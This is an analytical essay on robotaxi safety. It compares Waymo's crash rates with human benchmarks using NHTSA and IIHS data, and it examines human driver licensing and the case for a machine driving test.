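American crash counts come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes in which their automation was running at impact or in the 30 seconds before. At first the order covered any physical contact, so companies even reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 added minimum levels of property damage, similar to those at which human drivers must report a crash to the police (often $1,000). Anyone who compares raw totals from before and after the change could mistake the effect of the new minimums for an improvement in safety.

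The order does not require companies to report their mileage, and the crash data can mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that Waymo recorded its driverless cars as having no operator, while its former rival Cruise recorded a remote one. Selecting crashes with no operator therefore returns almost only Waymo's. Towing is also a poor measure of a crash's severity. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, because companies tow any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is light.

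### From crash reports to a crash rate

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most careful independent comparison. It is a preprint, written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The researchers took the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates, and excluded incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control, or without a real crash, which left 736 crashes.

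The researchers then read the company's account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the expense of the car's sensors and the company's fame. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of the crashes (22%). Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel had driven 49.957 million miles and were involved in 64 of these crashes.

The human crash rate comes from police records in the urban areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and federal estimates of the miles driven there. It excludes freeways, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars. Human drivers had 901,525 crash involvements in about 222 billion miles. An involvement is one vehicle in one crash, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. Waymo's crashes are also counted per vehicle. Nationally, there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles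 in 2022, so using the crash figure would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

The rate ratio is

(64/49.957)/(901,525/221,992) = 1.28/4.06 = 0.32

so Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. For the 95% confidence interval, the analyst works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error depends only on the two counts:

√(1/64 + 1/901,525) = 0.125

Multiplying and dividing the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.125), or 1.28, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. If chance is the only source of error, the data are consistent with a true reduction of about 60% to 75%.

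The calculation shows that whether the sample is large enough depends on the number of crashes, and 64 is enough to establish a difference this large. Hughes (2026) objects in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that the sample is too small, which is true for some kinds of crash. Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, with an interval from 62% below to 269% above.

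The verdict depends more on the researchers' judgement about which crashes a person would report than on chance. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles, which is almost twice the human rate. The researchers removed 308 of these because they judged that a person would not have reported them. Waymo's rate would match the human rate if about 139 of those removals were wrong. As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 16% of the crashes they had removed across all companies. If 16% of Waymo's 308 were put back, its rate would still be about 44% below the human rate.

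The results also differ by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in Phoenix than human drivers did, which could distort the overall reduction, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city changes it only from 68% to 67%.

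### Waymo's own results

Waymo publishes a comparison covering more than five times the mileage of the IIHS study. The table's totals for the three severity levels are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo reports.

| Crashes to June 2026 | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
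| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | −86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | −48% |

The first row is based on only three serious crashes, so its interval runs from about 85% to 99% fewer serious crashes. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only if it can obtain a police report that confirms it, so the count could omit a serious crash whose report is missing.

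The newest peer-reviewed results come from an older and smaller dataset. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied the same methods to 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025. It found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists than for human drivers. It also found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The larger dataset has so far confirmed these results, though Waymo's employees produced both.

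Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles. Most of the difference comes from the human benchmarks, which are 6.71 and 2.49.

Waymo builds these benchmarks from police records and local mileage, then adjusts them for where in the city its cars drive. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If robotaxis do 70% of their driving downtown, the adjusted benchmark is 4.8. A robotaxi rate of 3 crashes per million miles would be slightly higher than the unadjusted average but 38% lower than the adjusted benchmark.

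Waymo also corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police by dividing the number of reported crashes by 0.68. Without this correction, its overall injury reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, so the share in any one city may differ.

These choices can change the benchmark substantially. For the San Francisco area, Teoh and colleagues found about 1.3 human injury crashes per million miles, a fifth of Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. They did not correct for unreported crashes, and their area includes Oakland and other places around the bay where Waymo's cars were not operating. A sceptic could still compare Waymo's full count of injury crashes with the lower IIHS benchmarks. That would be unfair to Waymo, because its count includes minor injuries that people often don't report, but its cars would still have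 between 48% and 64% fewer injury crashes in each of the four cities. Waymo's cars therefore appear to have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, though how many fewer is uncertain.

### Companies whose crash rates nobody can calculate

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail. The study lists 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for all other companies, but these counts don't show how often the cars crash per mile.

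Of Cruise's 50 crashes, 41 happened in driverless operation, mostly in San Francisco. Human drivers in that area would have 41 crashes in about 17 million miles, so by this measure Cruise's cars were safer only if they had driven further than that. None of Zoox's 10 crashes happened in driverless operation, so they can't be used to judge the safety of the service it now runs.

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. That year it marked the crash descriptions in its federal reports as confidential, so outsiders cannot judge the crashes as the IIHS researchers did. The safety figures Tesla has promoted mainly concern its driver assistance, where a human is also watching the road. Baidu's robotaxis drive mostly in China, where the American order does not apply. Baidu announces total rides and distance but publishes no crash-by-crash data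 for others to check.

Jang assessed all the American operators without their mileage by comparing how often their cars struck another vehicle from behind with how often they were struck. Human drivers as a group strike exactly as often as they are struck, because every rear-end crash between two cars has one driver in each role. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck only 0.12 times for each time they were struck. Without Waymo the ratio is similar, at 0.14, but so few crashes remain that the interval runs from 0 to 0.45. A low ratio means that these cars seldom start the rear-end crashes they are in, but it doesn't measure how many crashes they have per mile.

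### What the mileage shows about deaths

The IIHS researchers found no fatal crashes in the federal reports up to the end of 2024, but at least two involving Waymo cars have happened since. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo in the Phoenix area and fell into the road, where another car struck and killed him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026).

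In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo was involved in two, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would be involved in two or fewer about 6% of the time. The 95% interval for Waymo compared with human drivers runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes to about 20% more.

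Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. If its true death rate is half that of human drivers, it would need roughly a billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is lower. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) says that Waymo's latest report covers 50 million more miles than the one before. At that pace, with quarterly reports, Waymo would reach a billion around the beginning of 2030. Until then, the case that its cars prevent deaths rests on the much stronger results for serious injuries.

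### Disputes over what the comparison means

Critics quoted by Infobae say that comparing new cars full of sensors with old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Insurance data partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that compared claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Emergency braking also does little about collisions at intersections, where Waymo's advantage is greatest.

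There is no equivalent benchmark for sober, attentive drivers, because no one records how many miles they drive. But suppose impaired and distracted drivers cause half of all injury crashes while covering very few of the miles. The remaining drivers would then have about half the average injury crash rate, and Waymo's rate would still be about 64% lower than theirs.

Crash rates depend on routes and hours as well as drivers. Nearly half of Waymo's police-reportable crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and low speeds make injuries less likely. Waymo replies that its adjusted benchmark reflects the same neighbourhoods. However, the mileage data can't be corrected for time of day, and people crash more often late at night. Without knowing when Waymo's cars drive most, nobody can tell whether this favours Waymo or human drivers.

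Injuries fell partly because some of the cars had nobody inside. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Among the more serious crashes, Jang found that 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Excluding empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. They don't explain why Waymo's cars have fewer crashes. Airbags deploy whether or not a passenger is present, and crashes that set one off also fell by 82%.

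Empty cars still add traffic, and Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If every mile with a passenger requires another without one, an 82% reduction per mile driven becomes about 64% per mile with a passenger, compared with people driving themselves.

Waymo counts all crashes regardless of fault, which is stricter than counting only those its cars caused. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or might have been, the main contributor to 10 of the 64 crashes. But they relied on the company's own descriptions, which can mislead. When Jang used a language model to analyse such descriptions, it identified only 7 of 26 crashes in which the points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle.

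A self-driving car can also provoke crashes that are legally someone else's fault, for instance by braking for no reason. If Waymo's cars often did this, other drivers should run into them unusually often. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than into human-driven cars, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. A car that brakes suddenly might instead make another driver swerve into a third vehicle. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records also leave out untouched vehicles. This is consistent, but it would miss the harm if self-driving cars provoke more of these crashes than human drivers do. The Standing General Order covers crashes to which an automated car allegedly contributed, so NHTSA could at least count the known cases separately.

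Koopman, the safety engineer who made the heavy-tail argument, told Infobae that dashboards of totals can serve as public relations and play down edge cases and traffic jams. A crash rate leaves out a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. To track these harms, an authority needs separate counts of traffic violations and blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo agrees that its comparison can't establish whether the cars are safe enough, and says it uses a safety case to establish that before each release.

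Pooling many software versions also hides changes. Suppose a bad update doubled Waymo's injury crash rate for eight weeks. At the recent pace, its cars would have about 41 injury crashes instead of 21, which someone watching weekly figures would probably notice. The all-time reduction would fall only from 82% to 80%. Waymo points out that studies of other safety technology also pool versions, and that splitting the miles makes each result less certain. Koopman himself told Streetsblog California in 2022 that it would be unreasonable to expect NHTSA to drive a billion miles for every release. An authority can avoid much of this problem by tracking frequent events, such as minor collisions and hard braking, for each version and using the pooled record for serious injuries.

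### Monitoring under Regulation No. 185

Under the Standing General Order, companies report crashes involving driving systems that no federal authority has approved. Regulation No. 185 instead makes in-service monitoring part of type approval, so manufacturers must keep collecting and reporting safety data after release. The regulation is not yet in force, so no such reports exist.

These duties let an authority check the safety case without comparing the cars with human drivers. Suppose a manufacturer claimed that its cars would hit a pedestrian no more than once in 10 million miles, but they hit 12 pedestrians in the first 50 million miles. If the claim were true, 12 or more collisions would happen in only about one in 200 periods of that length. The authority would have good reason to reopen the approval, even if human drivers on the same streets had hit more people.

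The authority needs the miles as well as the events to make that calculation. Teoh and colleagues recommend that American companies report mileage by month and place, separate driverless from supervised driving, and record crashes in the categories that police databases use. The same details would be just as useful in the guidance on Regulation No. 185. Countries that accept a car because another country approved it will particularly need them, since their roads may be quite unlike those where the manufacturer tested it.

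## How human drivers are licensed, and what carries over to machines

Authorities ask for much less evidence before they let a person drive alone. A British learner who has passed a theory test drives for about 40 minutes with an examiner and, if they pass, can drive alone the same day. Nobody stages a pedestrian behind a van or checks which combinations of speed and gap the learner has met. Several researchers have proposed a driving test for machines. Whether it would work depends on what the human test measures and what the examiner assumes.

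### What a learner has to do

Most people in Great Britain can start learning to drive at 17. The government's *Theory test* describes the test they take before the road test. One part has 50 multiple-choice questions, and the learner must get at least 43 right. In the other part, the hazard perception test, the learner watches 14 video clips of ordinary roads and clicks a mouse when a hazard starts to develop, such as a parked car beginning to pull out. The clips contain 15 hazards, each worth up to 5 points, and earlier clicks score more. The pass mark is 44 out of 75.

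The road test starts with an eyesight check, in which the learner must read a number plate from 20 metres. The drive takes about 40 minutes on public roads other than motorways, along a route that learners cannot look up beforehand, according to the official guide *What happens during the test*. The learner answers two questions about vehicle safety, does one reversing exercise (such as parking in a bay), stops and pulls away several times, and for part of the way follows a sat nav or traffic signs instead of the examiner's directions. The learner passes with no more than 15 minor faults and no serious or dangerous ones.

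In November 2025 the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the driving tests, cut the share of tests that include an emergency stop from one in three to one in seven. According to DVSA's *Making adjustments to the driving test* (2025), fewer interruptions let examiners use routes with faster and riskier roads. The agency thus made its only staged emergency less common in order to watch more ordinary driving. The emergency stop was never much like the van test, because the learner brakes at a signal from the examiner, which shows that they can stop the car quickly but not that they would notice a child.

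*Driver License Testing of Young Novice Drivers* (Haire, Williams and colleagues, 2011) catalogued every U.S. state's tests for NHTSA, using figures mostly from 2005 to 2008. California's road test took about 25 minutes, slightly longer than the national average of 22. Maryland's took 10 minutes and was held entirely on a closed course.

| | Great Britain | California |
|---|---|---|
| Eyesight | Number plate at 20 metres | 20/40 on an eye chart |
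| Theory | 50 questions, pass mark 86% | 46 questions, pass mark 85% |
| Hazard perception | 14 video clips | None |
| Road test | About 40 minutes | About 25 minutes |
| Theory tests passed | 45% | 57% |
| Road tests passed | About 50% | 68% |

The Californian pass rates come from one day's records in 2005 and cover only applicants under 18. The British rates come from NimbleFins' *Average Driving Test Pass Rates*, which uses official data available in March 2026. In May 2026 the road test pass rate reached a five-year high of 51.4%, according to The Independent's *UK's driving test pass rate soars to five-year high* (2026).

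A low pass rate can make a test look more selective than it is, because people who fail can try again. In the year to March 2025, learners in Great Britain took 900,260 road tests as a first attempt and 939,557 as a second or later one, according to figures the transport minister gave Parliament (Lightwood, 2026, *Driving Tests*). A learner with a 30% chance of passing each time has an 83% chance of passing within five attempts. Pass rates also depend on who applies. Automatic cars are easier to drive, yet learners passed only 44.6% of tests in them in 2025/26, according to The AA's *Automatic driving tests hit record high as EV transition reshapes learner market* (2026).

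Neither test includes most of the dangers a driver may later face. Examiners do not arrange for a child to run into the road, for example. Koopman (2020), in *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric*, asks whether anyone's driving test covered a spin, a burst tyre or the loss of the brakes. Another car ran a red light during his own test, but only by chance. British examiners cancel tests when the roads are icy, so learners never have to show that they can drive on snow.

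### Whether the tests predict crashes

The evidence that licensing tests make roads safer is weak. Haire and colleagues compared young drivers' fatal crash rates in states with harder and easier tests. After adjusting for older drivers' crash rates in the same states and for other licensing rules, they found no effect from the tests themselves. They also cite an international review that put the effect of theory tests on crash rates at exactly zero, and early research that found no fall in collisions from a longer road test California introduced in the 1990s.

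Those results don't prove that tests are useless. American tests are so similar that a moderate effect of the harder ones would be hard to detect, and only about a quarter of the states had reliable records of how many people failed. An older study that Haire and colleagues mention found somewhat fewer crashes among teenagers who had used an improved handbook and taken a test based on it.

A harder test could still help if it made people practise more. Connecticut raised the number of theory questions from 16 to 25 and the pass mark from 75% to 80%, and doubled the required practice driving from 20 hours to 40. Surveys before and after the change found no clear improvement in how well learners prepared. More than half of respondents had not done the 40 hours.

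Comparing test results with later crashes is difficult because most people who fail aren't allowed to drive. Queensland, Australia, made the comparison possible because drivers there took a hazard perception test when they were already driving alone on provisional licences. Horswill, Hill and Wetton reported in 2015 that those who failed were 25% more likely to crash over the next year while driving normally, after allowing for age, sex and how much they drove. So the test measures something related to crash risk, but it poorly predicts which drivers will crash. If 10% of those who pass crash within a year, only 12.5% of those who fail will.

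Britain's hazard perception test also seems to have reduced crashes a little. Wells and colleagues sent questionnaires to people who took the road test between 2001 and 2005, a period that began before the hazard test existed. In their first year, drivers who had taken the hazard test reported about 11% fewer crashes of the kind it should prevent than those who had not. These were crashes on public roads, above very low speeds, for which the driver accepted some blame. The estimate was imprecise and relied on drivers' own reports.

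Formal driver education has done worse in trials. In the best-known trial, researchers in DeKalb County, Georgia, randomly assigned about 16,000 high-school students to an intensive course of some 70 hours, a basic course or no course at school. The intensive course produced no lasting reduction in crashes. Lund, Williams and Zador reanalysed the data in 1986 and found that students assigned to the intensive course were more likely to get a licence, and also more likely to crash, than students assigned to no course. Any skill they gained was not enough to offset the added risk from more driving.

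New drivers pass the test well before they have finished learning. Mayhew, Simpson and Pak (2003) followed novices in Nova Scotia and found that their monthly crash rate fell by about 40% between the first month and the seventh. A good record under supervision also does not show that they are ready to drive alone. Gershon and colleagues (2018) recorded the driving of 90 teenagers in Virginia and found that crashes and near misses were eight times as common in their first three months of driving alone as in their last three months with an adult beside them. Similarly, an ADS's good record with a safety driver on board may not show that it is ready to drive without one.

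Graduated licensing has better evidence behind it than any of the tests. A new driver first drives with supervision, then alone with restrictions, and later without them. In California, people under 18 must practise for six months and 50 hours. For a year after passing, they generally can't drive late at night or carry passengers under 20 unless an older driver is in the car. Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) reviewed 34 evaluations of these systems, mostly comparisons of crash rates before and after a change in the law. Among 16-year-olds, crashes fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year, and crashes with injuries fell by a median of 21%.

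Part of this benefit comes from keeping 16-year-olds off the road, and the restrictions may only postpone some of the harm. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) compared fatal crashes in all American states over 22 years. The strongest licensing systems were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more among 18-year-olds, perhaps because some teenagers waited to drive until the restrictions no longer applied and then began with less practice. Limiting when and where beginners drive still has a larger measured effect than examining them more strictly.

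### Why so short a test is enough for a person

As a sample of driving, the British road test is too short to show that a learner is safe. If a learner drives 15 miles without a crash, the zero-failure formula shows with 95% confidence only that the learner crashes less often than once every five miles. The average driver in the American cities that the IIHS researchers studied has a police-reported crash about once every 250,000 miles. A learner who crashed a thousand times as often would still have a 94% chance of finishing the test without a crash.

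A 40-minute driving test can reveal bad habits because drivers make small mistakes far more often than they crash. A learner who drifts towards oncoming traffic or never checks the mirrors will probably show it in that time. But the examiner also has to infer how the learner would handle snow, a burst tyre or a child running into the road, and the test provides no direct evidence of these.

That inference rests on what nearly all people share. A 17-year-old has been looking at the world since birth and can tell a child from a litter bin in poor light. They have crossed thousands of roads on foot, know that people get hurt when cars hit them, and don't want to be hurt themselves. In *A driver test for self-driving cars* (2016), Koopman says the driving test is only half of the formula for a licence, and the other half is "being 16", the usual minimum age in the United States. A 12-year-old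 who drives well and knows all the rules still can't have a licence, because society doesn't trust them to recognise when something is wrong, stay out of danger and improvise.

Age is a crude measure of maturity, but authorities know how well it works. They have decades of crash records for millions of people who passed similar tests at similar ages, and each new learner comes from much the same population. In Bayesian terms, the examiner starts with a very strong prior, so the 40-minute driving test only has to check whether the learner lacks the basic skills that most people acquire with practice.

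Licensing also relies on more than the test. A British driver must have insurance, which costs more after a crash. A new driver who collects six penalty points within two years of passing loses the licence and has to take both tests again. Courts can ban dangerous drivers or send them to prison. These measures remove some of the worst drivers, discourage others, and limit the damage from a lenient examiner, but they don't reliably stop a bad driver before the first crash.

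### What an examiner cannot assume about a machine

A machine doesn't come with these shared abilities, so its test has to cover them. Sivak and Schoettle (2015), in *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, give the example of the eye test. A camera should easily pass a test of visual sharpness, but American eye tests don't check whether people can recognise what they see, presumably because everybody can. Sivak and Schoettle thought a computer might fail to recognise a fallen power line or a flooded road. Eleven years later, Waymo recalled its cars because of a problem with flooded roads, although the cars could detect the water.

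Other writers describe situations that require some knowledge of the world beyond traffic. A 2016 essay in The Conversation gives the example of a football rolling into a suburban street. A human driver who sees it will probably stop, because a child may be running after it. An article on Design & Reuse describes a mattress working loose from the roof of the car ahead. A sensible driver changes lane or drops back before it falls.

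A tester can stage either the ball or the mattress case. For example, a crew could roll a ball out from behind the van and measure whether the car slows down before any child appears. Many cars might pass, but the crew would learn only how they respond to balls. People respond sensibly to many odd events that no one has listed, and a test of general competence needs to establish whether machines do too. The ball and mattress examples don't show that machines can't.

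In some ways, though, testers can learn more about a machine than about a person. Learners drive as carefully as they can in front of an examiner, and some of them later speed, drive drunk or text at the wheel. An ADS doesn't get drunk, show off or lose patience. Unless its developers have trained it specially for the test, its behaviour on the test should be a fair guide to its behaviour in the same situations on the road. A machine can also take the test ten thousand times without getting tired, so testers can observe it for far longer than the 40 minutes of a human driving test.

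An ADS can still become impaired when its cameras get dirty or its sensors wear out or shift out of alignment. Sivak and Schoettle assume clean, working sensors throughout their discussion of machine vision, and a licensing test would probably be run on a well-maintained car. A licensing authority would also need regular inspections, or evidence that the car detects when its sensors are failing.

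People change slowly after they pass a driving test, mostly for the better until old age, but an ADS may get new software every few weeks. Its licence would therefore have to name a software version, and the authority would have to decide which updates need a new test. Frequent retesting is at least more practical for an ADS than for a person, because a computer can repeat much of the old test overnight.

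### The same fault in one driver and in a fleet

If an ADS passes a test with a dangerous weakness, it affects every car that runs the same software, whereas a human driver's weakness affects only the car that person is driving.

Suppose the weakness is failing to give way to cyclists at one kind of junction. The driver makes this mistake once every 10,000 miles, and one mistake in ten causes a collision. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year makes the mistake once a year and hits a cyclist about once in ten years. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year covers 150 million miles a year, the same distance as 15,000 such people.

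| Who has the fault | Mistakes a year | Collisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 0.1 |
| One in every 100 of 15,000 people | 150 | 15 |
| The whole fleet | 15,000 | 1,500 |

If a newly licensed person and a newly approved ADS each have a 1 in 100 chance of having the fault, the expected harm is the same. The 15,000 people will have about 15 collisions with cyclists a year, usually between 7 and 23. The fleet has a 99% chance of no collisions and a 1% chance of 1,500, which also averages 15. But an authority can plan for 15 collisions a year, while 1,500 would be a disaster.

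The amount of testing should reflect the fact that one verdict on the ADS replaces separate verdicts on the 15,000 people. Examiners spend at least 10,000 hours on road tests to license those people, or at least 40 minutes each. Testing the ADS for only 40 minutes would be far too little. A licence can last 50 years, so the 10,000 hours come to about 200 hours for each year the group drives. Even 200 hours a year would give the ADS's examiners time for 1,200 ten-minute runs on a track.

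A fault in shared software is much easier to correct once somebody finds it, because the company can update every car. The fleet would hit about four cyclists a day, so the company should notice within days. If it repaired every car after a week, the fleet would have had about 29 collisions, roughly as many as the 15,000 people cause in two years. The people would go on causing them, because most of the 150 who have the weakness don't know it, and nobody can correct it in all of them at once.

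Real repairs take longer. Waymo corrected the last affected car almost 13 weeks after releasing the software that caused its school bus fault, and more violations followed. If the repair took that long in the example, the fleet would hit about 370 cyclists. A rarer fault is harder to find. If the mistake led to a collision a thousand times less often, the fleet would have one or two a year, and several years might pass before anybody recognised a pattern, by which time the fleet could be ten times as large.

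Koopman has questioned whether passing a beginner's test is good enough for a whole fleet of self-driving cars. Simanaitis Says (2023) quotes him as asking, "what if every AV drove like a 16-year-old with a new license?" Society tolerates bad driving from beginners because they are a small share of all drivers and soon improve. An ADS as good as a new driver might pass the same test and then keep driving like one for millions of miles.

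### Whether a machine should get a learner's licence

Sivak and Schoettle argue that the reasoning behind graduated licensing mostly doesn't apply to machines, because a car either has the equipment and programming that a situation demands or lacks them. A teenager who practises in daylight gets better at steering and braking without thinking about them, and so has more attention to spare at night. An ADS has no attention to free up, and to drive at night it needs sensors that work in the dark, which practice in daylight can't provide.

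They make one exception. A manufacturer that believes its cars can handle everything except darkness and snow could take a test for the other conditions and receive a provisional licence that excludes those two. After improving the hardware or software, it could take the unrestricted test. Operating permits now work in a similar way, with the operational design domain as the restriction.

Sivak and Schoettle are right that machines don't learn to drive at night by driving in the day. But the claim that a system either can or cannot handle a situation fits a missing sensor better than a neural network, which may succeed 999 times and fail the next. Nobody can tell from the specification how reliably such a system will handle a situation, and a test can only estimate it.

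They also overlook a second purpose of graduated licensing, limiting harm while the authority still knows little about the driver. Crashes among 16-year-olds fell partly because they drove less in dangerous conditions, whether or not their skill improved. The same reasoning supports expanding a fleet, and the conditions it may drive in, only as its record grows. This holds even if the cars learn nothing from the early miles, because the authority still learns how safe they are. But a clean record in daylight is weak evidence of safety at night, so each new condition needs its own testing.

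Human licensing in Great Britain is moving in the same direction. New drivers there face no night or passenger restrictions, but in 2026 DVSA consulted on a minimum learning period before the road test, which is meant to give learners more experience rather than change the test.

### The case for a machine driving test

The dispute over a machine driving test is partly about American law. States license drivers and the federal government regulates vehicles, so a car that drives itself doesn't fit clearly under either authority. The Conversation reports that in February 2016 NHTSA told Google that the company's software could count as the "driver" for some regulatory purposes, but suggested that someone would need to develop tests to show that the software complied with the rules. The Manhattan Institute's *Why we need self-driving technology and how we can get it faster* recommends that states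 license automated driving systems much as they license people.

Sivak and Schoettle's main argument for a test is that manufacturers use different sensors, maps and software, so their cars will differ in ability just as people do. Several of their other reasons are out of date. In 2015 Google's cars had driven 1.2 million miles, but the publicly disclosed miles were all in and around two towns with detailed maps, and the company had no plans for places with snow. Manufacturers still differ, though, so Waymo's long record can't be used to judge a new company whose cars have never carried a passenger.

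In October 2024, Henry Liu, who leads the Michigan testing centre and its two-part assessment, called for a national test. *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (Krisher, 2024) reports that Liu wants it to check basic skills wherever a manufacturer plans to operate. The car should be able to turn left across traffic without a green arrow, halt at a stop sign, and detect and yield to a small pedestrian. Liu accepted that no test could prevent every crash, but pointed out that without one, American regulators act only after serious incidents. He said that a company confident enough to deploy its cars widely should find a basic test easy. The test might also reduce cities' resistance to the cars.

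Liu's centre would be an obvious place to hold such tests, so he has a stake in the matter. His argument is still good, because a basic test can stop an incompetent company without much burdening a competent one. The open-source system in the Michigan assessment failed most of the basic scenarios, so a simple test would have stopped any company from running it without a safety driver.

*Self-Driving Cars Should Have to Pass a Driving Test*, a Scientific American essay by a developer of automated shuttles, argues that the machine's test should be more rigorous than the human one, because nobody can rely on a machine having instinct, reflexes or a wish to survive. His test would include temporary construction zones, wrong-way drivers, and police officers whose directions contradict the traffic lights. He would give the same scenarios to human test drivers and certify any car that does at least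 as well. Using real people as the benchmark would avoid the arguments over simulated drivers, although people who know they are being tested are more alert than usual.

### The objection that a driving test assumes a human mind

Koopman objects most strongly to treating a driving test as sufficient. He agrees that an ADS that can't pass one has a serious problem. But human applicants also prove their age with a birth certificate, and he knows of no way to measure whether a machine has the judgement of a 16-year-old. He considers machine learning especially bad at recognising situations it can't handle, which a mature driver is supposed to notice.

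Koopman would replace the requirement of "being 16" with evidence of rigorous engineering. Engineers design an aircraft carefully and use tests to check that the design process worked, rather than certifying it on test flights alone. Koopman would hold developers of driving software to the same kind of safety standards before letting the car take a driving test. A reader's reply to his 2016 essay went further, arguing that maturity is a stage of human brain development and so doesn't apply to machines.

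His distinction between skill and judgement is sound, and the failures around school buses and construction zones support it. Cars that could follow lanes, stop for obstacles and obey signals still did the wrong thing in those situations. They would have passed a short test of basic skills, and most human examiners would have passed them too.

Engineering rigour is a less certain substitute for age than Koopman suggests. The link between age and crashes has been measured across millions of drivers, but only a few companies have put driverless cars on public roads, so nobody can measure how well a careful development process predicts safe driving. His essays also date from before any company had a long driverless record. A fleet's record of hundreds of millions of miles can replace some of the assumptions an examiner makes about a person, at least for the places and conditions in which the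 cars have driven. A new company has no such record, and an established company entering a new kind of road has little that applies there.

Liu and Koopman disagree more about the danger of having an official driving test than about the test itself. A company whose cars pass will tell the public that the government has found them safe, and a busy authority may be tempted to skip further assessment. Legislators could reduce that danger by requiring cars to pass the test before they can be assessed, then basing approval on the rest of the evidence.

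A machine test also needs rules on when a car may break traffic law, which human examiners leave to judgement. When a broken-down lorry blocks one lane of a two-lane road, most drivers wait for a gap and cross the double yellow line to get past it. Sivak and Schoettle ask whether a self-driving car should obey the law or break it in such cases to pass the test. They mention a Google car that kept circling a roundabout because its software rated that as the safest option, and the danger of joining fast motorway traffic at exactly the speed limit. An examiner can excuse a sensible breach when it happens, but the designers of a machine test must decide beforehand which breaches to accept, or they may reward cars that block the road.

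### Who answers for the driver

A human driver who causes a crash may be injured or lose money, their licence or their freedom. These risks can't deter software, but penalties can deter the company behind it, so the company's legal responsibility has to replace the driver's. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act gives each authorised system a responsible company, which regulators can fine or strip of its authorisation. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law.

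The fine for a single traffic offence is trivial for a company, and its executives don't risk injury themselves. But a company has reasons to care that a private driver doesn't: it sees every incident its cars record, it can afford to investigate them, and one terrible crash can end the business, as happened to Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The strength of these incentives depends on whether outsiders learn about the incidents, so honest reporting matters more for a fleet than for a person.

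Disqualification transfers best, but suspending an ADS can take thousands of cars off the road at once, while banning a person removes only one. A suspension can also leave passengers who have come to depend on those cars without a ride, so an authority may hesitate for longer than it should. Partial bans reduce this problem. When California took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways in November 2026, they could continue on city streets, much as a court might let a driver keep a licence with restrictions.

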